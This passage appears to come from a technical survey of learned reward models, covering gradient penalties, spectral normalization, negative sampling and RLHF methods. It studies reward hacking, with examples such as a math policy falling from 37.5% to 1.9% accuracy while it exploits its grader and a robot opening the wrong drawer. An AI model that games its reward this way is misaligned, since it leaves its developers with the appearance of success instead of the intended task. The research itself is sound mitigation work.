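All three versions helped in almost every task, but applying the penalty at points between expert and agent generally gave the highest and steadiest returns. Blondé and colleagues suggest that this choice makes rewards rise smoothly from the agent's current behaviour to the expert's. As the agent improves, the lines between agent and expert get shorter, and the penalty concentrates on the region the agent still has to cross. The noise in the other two versions stays the same size throughout, and it was so large compared with the distance between expert and agent that those two versions behaved almost identically.

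The choice of points matters for states outside the data because the penalty has no direct effect where no points fall. In the earlier example, the reward *r*(*x*) = *a* max(0, *x*) − *b* max(0, −*x*) is trained on *x* from −2 to 0. The slope at every training point is *b*, so a penalty at those points constrains *b* and leaves *a* at its initial value. If *a* starts at 5, the penalty can be zero while the network outputs 15 at *x* = 3.

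Online training reduces this problem because the points change as the policy visits new states. With a frozen network, the developer has to choose the points before knowing which states the policy will visit.

### Spectral normalization

*Spectral normalization* constrains the network's weights instead of its slopes at particular points. The *spectral norm* of a weight matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. A ReLU never increases the distance between two inputs, so the Lipschitz constant of a simple ReLU network is at most the product of its layers' spectral norms. Three layers with norms of 2, 3 and 5 give a bound of 30. Spectral normalization divides each matrix by its norm, so every layer has a norm of 1 and the network's slope is at most 1 everywhere, including far outside the data.

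This guarantee restricts the network more than necessary, because the product of the layers' spectral norms usually overstates the true Lipschitz constant. For example, the function *x* can be written as max(0, *x*) − max(0, −*x*), a network with two layers that each have a spectral norm of √2. The product is 2, although the slope is 1. Normalizing both layers to a spectral norm of 1 turns the function into *x*/2, which halves the slope even though the original function already met the limit of 1.

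The two methods also differ in which function they constrain. Blondé and colleagues penalize the slope of *D*, but the policy receives a reward computed from *D*. If *D* has a slope of 1 at some point, the slopes of the common rewards there are:

| *D* at that point | −ln(1 − *D*) | ln *D* | ln *D* − ln(1 − *D*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | 100 | 101 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 1.01 | 101 |

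Early in training, the discriminator easily distinguishes the agent's behaviour from the expert's, so *D* is near 0 on the agent's behaviour. The reward −ln(1 − *D*) is then about as smooth as *D* itself, while ln *D* can be extremely steep. Blondé and colleagues give this as a reason ln *D* did badly in their tests. They argue that −ln(1 − *D*) stays smooth in practice because *D* approaches 0.5, not 1, on a successful agent's behaviour.

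That argument depends on the discriminator continuing to train. A policy that trains against a frozen discriminator could push *D* toward 1, where limiting the slope of *D* hardly limits the slope of the reward. If *D* is 0.5 and rises with a slope just under 1, it gets close to 1 within a distance of about 0.5, and the reward can become very large. Constraining the raw output *f* avoids this because the reward, ln(1 + e<sup>*f*</sup>), never changes faster than *f*. Spectral normalization of the whole network therefore also limits the reward's slope.

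### From smooth rewards to smooth values

Policies in these experiments learn from a value network, so Blondé and colleagues asked whether a smooth reward also produces a smooth value function. Their theorem assumes that each action has one certain result and that the policy always chooses the same action in a given state. Let δ be the largest slope of the reward, *A* the largest slope of the next state with respect to the current state and action, and *B* the largest slope of the policy's action with respect to the state. With *n* rewards still to come, their bound on the slope of *Q* is

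$$\delta \sqrt{\sum_{k=0}^{n-1} (\gamma^2 C)^k}, \qquad C = A^2 \max(1, B^2).$$

This constant is too small, because the proof adds up squared terms and leaves out their cross products. Suppose the state never changes, the reward is δ*s*, γ = 0.9 and two rewards remain. The return is then δ*s* + 0.9δ*s*, which has a slope of 1.9δ, but the formula allows only 1.35δ. Applying the triangle inequality to the same quantities gives a bound that does hold:

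$$\delta \sum_{k=0}^{n-1} (\gamma c)^k, \qquad c = A\sqrt{1 + B^2}.$$

In the example, this is exactly 1.9δ.

The correction changes the numbers but not the main conclusion. A small change in the state can grow by a factor of *c* at every step, while discounting multiplies its effect by γ. If *c* = 1 and γ = 0.99, the value's slope cannot exceed 100δ. If *c* = 1.1, the bound for 100 remaining steps is about 57,000δ. Blondé and colleagues call this growth *compounding variations*, by analogy with the compounding mistakes of a policy that copies an expert. It is likely to be worst when a slightly different push leads to a very different future, as when a robot is about to fall.

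A smooth reward therefore gives a smooth value function only if the environment and the policy do not amplify small differences too much. The theorem also concerns the exact value function of the learned reward, which a value network may fail to approximate. If the learned reward is wrong, even a smooth value function guides the policy toward the wrong behavior.

### Experiments with discriminators that keep training

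Blondé and colleagues tested the penalty on six simulated control tasks, from balancing a double pendulum to making a humanoid run. Agents had up to ten expert demonstrations, each reduced to about 50 moments. Training was *off-policy*, meaning both the policy and the discriminator learned from a store of past behaviour.

Without the gradient penalty, agents in most of these tests collected hardly any true reward. Spectral normalization alone helped slightly. Combining it with random expert labels between 0.7 and 1.2, instead of a fixed label of 1, helped considerably, but the agents' return was still far below the expert's. With the gradient penalty, agents came close to the expert's return. The researchers concluded that, in their setting, the penalty was necessary and sufficient for good performance.

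They also measured how often the discriminator's slope stayed below 1 on the actions the policy chose. On a smoothed scale from 0 to 1, the result was close to 1 with the penalty applied between expert and agent, between 0.1 and 0.7 with the noise-based versions, and near 0 with no penalty. Return generally rose and fell with this measure. But the penalty settings affected both, so the correlation alone can't establish that smoothness caused the higher returns.

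The penalty mattered much less in *on-policy* training, where agents learn only from their latest behaviour. These agents reached top performance without it in most tasks, and in two of those tasks they did so sooner than with it. If the penalty worked mainly by preventing extrapolation errors, we would expect a clearer benefit in both settings. Blondé and colleagues instead blame sharp peaks in the reward around expert samples, which spread into the value network when it trains on its own estimates.

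Orsini and colleagues found the gradient penalty even less important. They compared seven ways of regularizing a discriminator on ten tasks. Spectral normalization performed best overall. The gradient penalty was slightly worse, on par with two standard techniques: *dropout*, which switches off random units during training, and *weight decay*, which continually shrinks the weights. Neither explicitly constrains slopes.

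On the four easiest tasks, which Blondé and colleagues had also used, agents did very well without a regularizer. The learning rate probably explains part of this. Without a regularizer, the best rate for the discriminator was 10<sup>−6</sup>, at least a hundred times lower than the best rate for the policy. A discriminator that learns this slowly is less likely to develop sharp peaks. Orsini and colleagues therefore caution against changing one setting while holding the others fixed, since this can make a technique look essential when changing another setting would have had the same effect.

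Regularization helped on the harder tasks, such as humanoid running and manipulating objects with a robot hand, and it helped more with human demonstrations than with machine-generated ones. A target slope of 1 was slightly better in most tasks, but a target of 0 was significantly better for hammering a nail with human demonstrations. In some tasks, the best regularizer depended on whether the inputs had been rescaled, as one would expect if slopes depend on the inputs' units.

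Blondé and colleagues replied in a later version of their paper that dropout and weight decay also make a network smoother, though less directly. That is plausible and would reconcile most of the results. It would also mean that many ordinary training choices make a network smoother, so a gradient penalty isn't a special safeguard.

Neither study shows that smoothness alone controls a reward outside its data. Their discriminators kept training on the policy's behaviour, which corrects overrated states even without a limit on slope. Blondé and colleagues also tested a reward that they fixed before policy training, which rewarded agents for staying in states that resembled the expert's. Agents trained on it learned to stay upright until the episode ended, but improved no further because nearly all their behaviour earned the same reward. They did not apply the gradient penalty to this reward,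 so the experiment does not test the penalty on a frozen network.

*On the Benefits of Inducing Local Lipschitzness* (2021) trained both the policy and the discriminator to be smooth near the states they encountered, then added noise to the policy's observations at test time. The resulting policies were much more robust to the noise than ordinary ones. A Lipschitz bound should be most useful in this setting, because noisy observations stay close to states seen in training, so *Ld* is small.

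### Limits on slope in language models

A global bound is much harder to use on reward models for text. *Self-attention*, the operation by which a language model combines information from different tokens, has no finite Lipschitz constant in its usual form. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) modified self-attention and constrained every weight matrix during training. Their largest model had 145 million parameters and learned to predict the next token of internet text.

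With a Lipschitz bound of 10, the model predicted 21% of tokens correctly, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary model. Matching the ordinary model required raising the bound to 10<sup>264</sup>, which is too large to usefully limit a reward. The model's actual sensitivity was probably far lower, because the bound multiplies worst cases that rarely occur together. On one batch of text, the largest internal value was 160 in the constrained model and 148,480 in the ordinary one.

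Lipschitz constraints do not always reduce performance so much. For a small image classifier, Newhouse and colleagues reduced the bound from about 7,600 to 15 while accuracy stayed at 45%. The constrained classifier also kept more of its accuracy under adversarial attack. These models predicted words and labelled images, so the experiments indicate how much performance a reward model might lose under a constraint, but not whether the constraint would prevent overoptimization.

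A direct test would train policies on two reward models that differed only in the constraint. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) uses this kind of design to test adversarial training instead, comparing policies trained on the resulting reward models with policies trained on ordinary ones. It first rescales each reward model's scores to a common mean and spread. A test of slope constraints would need the same step, because otherwise a flatter reward could be the same reward in smaller units.

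Several recent methods for language models limit something other than the reward's slope with respect to its input. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) caps the reward's value. It subtracts the score of a reference response from the score of the policy's response, then passes the difference through a sigmoid. A difference of 2 becomes a reward of 0.88, and a difference of 40 becomes almost exactly 1.

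This can prevent a few very large overestimates from dominating training. Suppose one response in twenty scores 40 points above the reference and the rest score 1 point below it. The average raw advantage is 1.05, so the policy looks better than one that always matches the reference. After the sigmoid, its average reward is 0.31, below the 0.5 for always matching the reference. But the sigmoid preserves the order of responses to the same prompt, so a policy that produces the overrated response every time still receives the highest reward.

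### Which gradient does gradient regularization penalize?

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* sounds as if it applied a gradient penalty to the reward model, but it leaves the reward model unchanged. Let φ be the policy's weights and *J*(φ) its average learned reward. The method maximizes

$$J(\phi) - \gamma\,\lVert \nabla_\phi J(\phi) \rVert^2,$$

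where γ is now the strength of the penalty, not a discount factor. The gradient is with respect to the policy's weights. It measures how much the average reward would change if the policy changed slightly, whereas the penalty of Blondé and colleagues measures how much a discriminator's output changes when its input does.

The paper's theoretical argument for the gradient penalty assumes that the true reward is Lipschitz, so two very similar responses must have similar true rewards. If the learned reward gives them very different scores, at least one score must be wrong. Under further assumptions, a policy whose average reward hardly changes when its weights change will rarely produce such pairs. The penalty should therefore steer the policy toward responses that the reward model scores more accurately. The proof covers policies with continuous actions, so it applies to text only by analogy.

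In the paper's reward-model experiments, GPT-4.1 nano supplied the training preferences and later judged the policies. The table shows how often it preferred the policy's response to a reference response.

| Policy size | Before reinforcement learning | No restraint | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
| 1.5 billion | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
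| 3 billion | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |

The effect was larger when a small language model graded school mathematics. A policy with 1.5 billion parameters initially solved 37.5% of the problems, but only 1.9% after training on the grader's scores with no regularization. The policy reached 55.5% with a KL penalty and 67.8% with gradient regularization. In a similar run with a smaller policy, the gradient grew at about the time the policy began to exploit the grader, which suggests that developers could also use this growth as a warning sign.

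The main weakness of the method is that the learned reward can be wrong even where its gradient is small. The paper warns that the penalty could favour broad regions of high but undeserved reward, though its experiments did not encounter this problem. Tiwari and colleagues found something similar in a process reward model, where the tokens that inflated its scores still did so after small changes. The empty sentence that earned a perfect score from another process reward model may be a further example, since many rewordings of it would also contain no mistakes.

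A third kind of sensitivity concerns the reward model's own weights. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, start from the fact that policy training reinforces a response only if it scores above the average of a group of responses to the same prompt. They ask how much the reward model's output head would have to change before a response moved to the other side of the average. For response *j* the answer is

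$$\Delta_j = \frac{|A_j|}{\lVert h_j - \bar h \rVert},$$

where *A*<sub>j</sub> is its score minus the group's average, *h*<sub>j</sub> is the reward model's internal representation of the response, and *h̄* is the group's average representation. The method multiplies each response's influence on training by 1 − ε/Δ<sub>j</sub>, where ε is the size of change that the developer wants to guard against.

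Suppose a response scores 0.6 above average and its representation is 3 away from the group's. Then Δ = 0.2, and with ε = 0.1 the response's influence is multiplied by 0.5. If the distance is 12, Δ falls to 0.05 and the multiplier becomes −1, so training makes the response less probable despite its above-average score. A response farther from the group therefore needs a larger advantage before training reinforces it.

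Ono and colleagues tested the method on summaries and general instructions, using a gold reward model as the true reward. In most settings, their policies had the highest win rate in a comparison that included ensembles and another method that needs the reward model's training data. Their method needs only the reward model and the policy's current responses, so it is practical for reward models that someone else trained.

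The drawback of this convenience is that the method measures how unusual a response is compared with the policy's other current responses, not with the reward model's training data. If a policy has gradually learned to write everything in an overrated style, its responses resemble one another and none stands out as unusual. Training on negative samples addresses extrapolation more directly, because it gives the network low targets at chosen points outside its data.

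## Does training on negative samples lower rewards outside the data?

A *negative sample* is a state or action that developers invent, or take from other data, and train the reward network to score low. Online training produces these samples automatically, but with a fixed dataset, developers have to choose them. Training on negative samples lowers rewards near those samples, but rewards further away can stay too high. Good behaviour also gets a low reward if it is among the samples.

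The one-dimensional example shows how local the effect can be. The true reward is −|*x*| and the data cover *x* from −2 to 0. Suppose the network has one more unit, which is active only above 2:

$$r(x) = a \max(0, x) + c \max(0, x - 2) - b \max(0, -x).$$

Training on a negative sample at *x* = 1 with a target of −1 moves *a* to −1, which makes the learned reward correct up to *x* = 2. But the gradient with respect to *c* is zero at *x* = 1, so *c* keeps its starting value. If *c* starts at 4, the network outputs 7 at *x* = 5, where the true reward is −5.

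### Noise around demonstrations

The easiest negative samples to make are demonstrations with random noise added. *Learning Self-Correctable Policies and Value Functions from Demonstrations with Negative Sampling* (2019) used them to train value functions. Its method, VINS, shifts demonstrated states at random and trains the value to fall in proportion to the shift. VINS drops the negative samples once the policy can act in the environment, because the policy then collects bad trajectories on its own.

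*SR-Reward* applies the idea to rewards. Its reward starts from the *successor representation*, which counts how often the expert is expected to visit each state and action from now on, with later visits discounted. Continuous states almost never recur, so a network counts learned features φ instead:

$$M(s,a) = \phi(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[M(s',a')], \qquad r(s,a) = \lVert M(s,a) \rVert.$$

The length of *M* serves as a rough count of how often the expert visits a state and action, so common expert behaviour earns a high reward. The network learns this equation from demonstrations alone, and nothing in it lowers the reward elsewhere. Each training step therefore adds the following:

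1. Add random noise with a standard deviation of β to a demonstrated state and action.
2. Measure the distance *d* between the original and the noisy version, using the learned features of the state and the action itself.
3. Train the reward of the noisy version toward exp(−*d*/σ²) times the reward of the original.

With σ² = 0.1, the factor is 0.61 at a distance of 0.05 and 0.05 at a distance of 0.3. The experiments with a simulated robot hand used a similar value, 0.09. For running robots such as HalfCheetah, σ² was 9, which made the penalty much weaker. The state features are never negative and always sum to 1, so two states can be at most 1.41 apart. This means that if only the state changes, the target never falls below 85% of the original reward. Noise in HalfCheetah's six motor commands lowers the target further, typically to about three quarters of the original reward.

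In a small maze with ten demonstrations, a network trained without negative samples gave high rewards in areas the expert never entered. Adding negative samples made those rewards much lower, and the network still gave higher rewards for moving left on the upper part of the route, where the expert moves left. In the robot-hand task, corrupting trajectories barely changed the return predicted by the uncorrected network. With negative samples, the predicted return dropped at the lowest noise level and then fell steeply. However, this test corrupts trajectories with the same kind of noise that produced the negative samples, so it doesn't show how the network scores other unfamiliar behaviour.

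Policies trained offline on the learned reward did well. The table shows some results for one of two offline algorithms, on a scale where 100 is roughly expert level.

| Task | Copying the expert | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 104.9 | 106.2 | 106.0 |
| Walker2d | 71.4 | 84.0 | 74.5 |
| Door opening | 76.9 | 78.3 | 104.1 |
| Hammering | 114.3 | 71.3 | 117.2 |
| Stacking cubes | 51.4 | none in the data | 71.0 |
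| Turning a faucet | 20.3 | none in the data | 51.6 |

Much of this performance may come from the expert data, the offline algorithm's conservatism and selecting the best version of each policy by its true return. A more direct test compared rewards trained with and without negative samples on three object-handling tasks. Training with negative samples gave similar or better results on all three, and exponential decay worked better than the linear decay from VINS.

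In the cube-stacking task, adding more noise by using large values of β tended to make the policy worse. The researchers recommend a β close to the natural variation in the demonstrations, which keeps the negative samples near the data. They acknowledge that the method does not prevent overestimates for behaviour that differs greatly from the expert's.

Random noise also seems badly suited to correcting the reward errors that policies find. It shifts a given input by more than five standard deviations only about once in 1.7 million samples, whereas a policy can keep increasing one joint speed until it is far outside the data. Many noisy states are also physically impossible because, for example, their sine and cosine values match no angle. A network could learn to penalize these states and still overrate ones that a robot can reach.

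### Rollouts in a learned model

CLARE, an algorithm by Yue and colleagues, instead takes its negative samples from simulated behaviour. It trains several networks on the recorded data to predict the next state, uses them as a simulator to train a policy, and lowers the reward for what the policy does there. The samples therefore come from behaviour that scores highly under the current reward, as they would in online training.

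CLARE uses expert data and a larger, more varied dataset of lower quality. Its reward update minimizes

$$Z\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{model}}[r] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}[r] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{all data}}[\beta r] \;+\; Z\,\psi(r).$$

The first term lowers the reward on simulated behaviour, and the second raises it on expert data. The third raises or lowers the reward on each recorded state and action according to a weight β(*s*,*a*), which is unrelated to the noise level β above. The last term, with ψ(*r*) = *r*², keeps rewards from growing without limit in either direction. *Z* is 1 plus the average weight, which equals 1 for the weights used in the experiments.

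The weights depend on how uncertain the model is about what happens next. If the uncertainty at an expert sample is above a chosen threshold, the sample's weight exactly cancels the upward push from the second term. CLARE then spreads the cancelled push evenly over all samples below the threshold, expert or not.

Suppose there are 5,000 expert samples and 5,000 others, and the model is uncertain about 1,000 of each. The uncertain expert samples lose their upward push, which is 20% of the total. This 20% is spread over the remaining 8,000 samples, half of which are expert samples. Expert samples then receive 90% of the upward push and the others 10%. The policy can therefore earn reward for ordinary behaviour where the model is reliable, but is not encouraged to follow the expert where the model is unreliable.

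CLARE had the highest average return of six methods in 11 of 12 comparisons on simulated robots. The next table shows the results with 5,000 expert samples and 5,000 from a random policy, where copying all the data works badly.

| Robot | CLARE | Best other method | Copying the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 2,874 | 257 | 18 |
| Hopper | 1,892 | 524 | 110 |
| Ant | 1,960 | 1,000 | −428 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,114 | 124 | −87 |

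Simulated negative samples alone were probably not enough. Setting all weights to zero reduces the loss to ordinary maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning inside the model, and performance was then worse and less stable. Yue and colleagues also combined that older method with a cautious offline algorithm, but the combination's average return did not exceed 114 in any of the 12 comparisons.

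As with SR-Reward, the researchers tuned the method using true returns. They tried three uncertainty thresholds and reported the best one for each experiment. Lower thresholds keep the policy closer to the data, but the best value varied between tasks.

Simulation can produce negative samples farther from the recorded data than noise can. However, each simulated trajectory starts from a recorded state and lasts only five steps, presumably because model errors accumulate, so the reward network never trains on states that take more than five steps to reach. CLARE also trains seven prediction networks and keeps five, though training took less than an hour on one graphics card.

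### Unlabelled recordings and false negatives

Robots and other systems often produce many recordings that nobody has labelled as good or bad. *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience* (Żołna, Novikov et al., 2020) uses these recordings as negative samples in a method called ORIL. In ORIL, a classifier *R*(*s*) is trained to distinguish demonstrations from unlabelled recordings, and its output is the reward for training a policy offline.

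Treating all the unlabelled data as negative penalises good behaviour, because some of the unlabelled episodes are successful. In the robot-arm tasks, about a quarter of the 8,000 episodes succeeded, and the researchers used only about one in sixteen of these as demonstrations. The other successful episodes were labelled as negative, making them *false negatives*.

Camera images almost never recur exactly, so a large network can memorize the demonstrations and give every other success a reward near 0. False negatives would do little harm if the same states recurred often. Suppose a state occurs only in successful episodes, and a quarter of the unlabelled episodes are successes. The state is then four times as common in the demonstrations as in the unlabelled data, so the best possible classifier outputs 0.8 for it and 0 for a state that occurs only in failures.

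*Positive-unlabelled learning* corrects for this. It assumes that a share η of the unlabelled behaviour is good, and subtracts the loss that this share would contribute if it were treated as negative:

$$\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}[-\ln R] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{unlabelled}}[-\ln(1-R)] - \eta\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}[-\ln(1-R)].$$

If *f* is the classifier's raw output, the two expert terms add up to −η*f*, so the demonstrations push *f* upward with constant strength η. In an ordinary classifier this push fades as *R* approaches 1, so once the network has memorized the demonstrations, training mostly lowers the reward of unlabelled successes. With the correction, the demonstrations keep raising the reward of other states that share their features.

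The table gives average returns for two of the four robot-arm tasks.

| Reward | Slide | Stack banana |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for demonstrations, 0 for everything else | 58 | 208 |
| Classifier without the correction | 173 | 232 |
| Classifier with the correction | 214 | 257 |
| True reward | 312 | 300 |

The first row shows what a classifier would give if it had completely memorized its training data. The classifiers in the other rows trained on randomly altered images and only half the unlabelled data, which makes memorizing harder. These precautions helped more than the correction did in Slide, and about as much in Stack banana.

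The correction can also cause overestimates if η is too high. Suppose a quarter of the unlabelled episodes succeed, and all of the successes and a third of the failures pass through a certain state the same number of times, so half of the episodes that reach it succeed. The best reward for that state is 0.5 with η = 0.25, but 1 with η = 0.5. Żołna and colleagues used η = 0.5 in every task, including those in which only about a quarter of the episodes succeeded.

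Choosing η is therefore a trade-off between false negatives and missed overestimates. Xu and Denil (2019) had already connected the two problems in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*. Some reward networks give rewards that are too high, which policies exploit, while discriminators tend to become so good at recognizing the policy that they give low rewards everywhere. Xu and Denil report that positive-unlabelled learning drastically improved both kinds of reward.

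Unlabelled recordings contain only states that occurred, so the negative samples are physically possible and can include realistic failures. They also take little effort to obtain if the recordings already exist. But ORIL does not train the reward network to give low rewards to states missing from both datasets, and its experiments trained policies only offline.

### Success classifiers and recorded failures

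When full demonstrations are unavailable, developers can train a classifier on examples of success, such as images of a block at its goal, and use its output as a reward. *Variational Inverse Control with Events* (Fu, Singh and colleagues, 2018) points out that it is unclear how to choose the classifier's negative samples, and that a policy can learn to exploit the classifier.

They compared a fixed classifier, whose negative samples came from a random policy, with their own method, VICE, which kept retraining the classifier on states from the current policy. The table shows the final distance to the goal (lower is better) in the version of the task where the policy is meant to be at the goal at every step. For comparison, the last column is for a policy that received a true reward of 1 inside the goal region and 0 elsewhere.

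| Task | Fixed classifier | VICE | True reward for reaching the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Ant | 2.71 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| Pusher | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.17 |

The ant, a four-legged robot, started 3 metres from its goal and made almost no progress with the fixed classifier. In a version of the task that required it to reach the goal only once, it ended 3.93 metres away on average, further than where it started. The policy may have found states that the classifier overrated, or the classifier may have failed to guide the policy because it gave all early states nearly the same score. The distances are consistent with both explanations.

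Retraining on the current policy requires new interaction, which is expensive on real robots. Recent robot reward models are therefore trained on failures prepared in advance. *RoboReward* (2026) creates artificial examples of failure and partial success from datasets that consist mostly of successes. *DenseReward* (2026) generates 27,000 simulated episodes of success and failure, with rewards for intermediate states as well as the outcome.

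*RoboReward* reports a correlation of 0.83, across three simulated tasks, between a reward model's accuracy on held-out episodes and the success of policies trained with it. The reward models included an untrained base model and versions from different stages of training. The result shows that a much more accurate reward model usually helps, but it does not establish that a highly accurate one is safe to optimize.

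In Luo and colleagues' drawer task, three training runs with RoboReward-8B as the reward model raised the success rate by 5.9 percentage points, but they also raised the rate of opening the wrong drawer by 11.6 points. Smoothly opening the wrong drawer looks much like success, and the artificial failures in RoboReward-8B's training data evidently did not train it to give this mistake a low score.

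Success classifiers can cause the same problem when they are used to end attempts. The recommended setup for training a policy on Robometer, the other reward network in that study, ends an attempt once the predicted probability of success exceeds 0.6. Luo and colleagues found that the prediction passed this threshold in 89% of wrong-drawer failures but only 73% of successes.

Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, argue that artificial failures are no substitute for recordings of real robot failures. They tested three robot reward models on videos that people had rated. One of them, ReWiND, had been trained to give a score of 0 to shuffled or otherwise altered recordings of success. The three models' rankings matched people's 72% to 77% of the time on simple pick-and-place tasks, but only 52% to 62% of the time on tasks that involve tools.

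In one video, a robot spilled some of the nuts it was supposed to pour onto a plate, and ReWiND's score kept rising. Tian and colleagues explain that negative samples made by altering successful attempts cannot represent the mistakes a robot makes when it reacts to its surroundings. This is plausible, but the models without such samples also did badly, so the comparison does not isolate the cause. Better evidence comes from a test in which they showed one of the other models videos of real failures before it scored new attempts. It then agreed with people more often and made fewer serious overestimates.

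### Caution outside the reward network

Some methods leave the reward network without negative samples and put the caution in the value function. *BiCQL-ML* alternates between two steps. In the first, it trains a value function *Q* on the current reward, with an extra loss

$$\alpha\Big(\log \sum_{a'} \exp Q(s,a') - Q(s,a)\Big),$$

where *a* is the recorded action. This lowers the values of all actions and raises the value of the recorded one, so untried actions end up looking worse. In the second step, it trains the reward network to match

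$$r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma \log \sum_{a'} \exp Q(s',a').$$

The second step uses only recorded transitions, so the reward network has no target for untried actions, although the value function assigns them low values. The missing targets should do little harm if the policy uses the value function directly. If developers keep only the reward network and train a new policy on it, the rewards for untried actions again depend on how the network extrapolates.

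A reward can also be cautious by construction. Chaudhary and Behera (2025), in *From Novelty to Imitation*, train one network *g* to copy the outputs of a fixed random network *f* on expert transitions *x*, and define the reward as

$$r(x) = -\lVert f(x) - g(x) \rVert^2.$$

The reward is close to its maximum of 0 where *g* copies *f* well, which should be near the expert data, and is usually lower elsewhere. Training needs no negative samples, so it avoids false negatives. But their theorem covers only averages, and it assumes that the error is larger on some part of the unfamiliar transitions. Maximizing this reward would push a policy toward unfamiliar transitions on which the two networks happen to agree.

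### Coverage and lost extrapolation

| Method | Where the reward gets low targets | Main cost or requirement | Good behaviour at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SR-Reward* | Close to demonstrations | Choosing two noise settings | Small improvements on the expert |
| CLARE | Up to five simulated steps from the data | A model of the environment | Useful behaviour absent from the data |
| ORIL | States in unlabelled recordings | A large set of recordings and a guess at η | Unlabelled successes |
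| VICE | States the current policy visits | New interaction throughout training | Successes by the policy |
| *RoboReward* | Artificial failures | Creating and labelling failures | Successes with a wrong label |
| *BiCQL-ML* | None, as only the values of untried actions fall | A second network for values | Untried actions, while the value function is in use |

Treating unfamiliar states as negative samples makes it harder for a policy to outperform its data. For example, T-REX's running robot outperformed its demonstrations because the reward kept rising at speeds outside the data. The reward would not have kept rising if the developers had used those speeds as negative samples. CLARE trains its policy to match a weighted mixture of the recorded data. With equal amounts of expert and mediocre HalfCheetah data, the policy's return was 4,889, just above the mediocre data's 4,668 and far below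 the expert's 10,749.

A reward trained on noisy behaviour can still rise beyond the best demonstration. D-REX allows this because it only ranks noisier behaviour lower. *SR-Reward* instead sets the reward of each noisy sample to a fraction of the expert's, which makes the expert's behaviour a local peak. D-REX's rankings allow more useful extrapolation, but also more overestimation.

Choosing negative samples because they are bad, rather than just unfamiliar, avoids much of this trade-off. Examples include recorded failures and the adversarial responses that Bukharin and colleagues used to retrain language reward models. Both need evidence that the behaviour is bad, such as a person's judgment or a low score from a second model. Noise and simulated rollouts do not provide this evidence.

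### Tests with policies that could leave the data

Most of these experiments used offline algorithms, which keep the policy near the data whether or not the reward is right. In a few, the policy acted freely while it trained on a fixed reward, and their results conflict.

*SR-Reward* trained a reward network on HalfCheetah demonstrations, froze it, and then trained a new policy on it online for a million steps. The policy's return was notably lower than that of a policy trained on the true reward, even though negative samples had helped somewhat. The paper attributes this to wrong rewards in regions far from the demonstrations.

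CLARE's reward did better. When Yue and colleagues used it to train a policy in the real simulator instead of the learned model, the policy learned well and more steadily than with the true reward. This may be because CLARE's negative samples came from policies that were already maximizing its reward, so they included some of the errors that a new policy would exploit. But the two studies used different data and algorithms, so the difference may have other causes.

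*BiCQL-ML* also trained new policies on its finished reward. These policies outperformed three older imitation methods on three of four simulated robots when given one expert trajectory, and matched or beat them on all four when given ten. This is somewhat surprising, because the reward network was trained without negative samples. Three of the robots can fall over, so a reward that mostly encourages staying upright may have contributed to the result. On HalfCheetah, which cannot fall, one of the older methods did slightly better with one trajectory.
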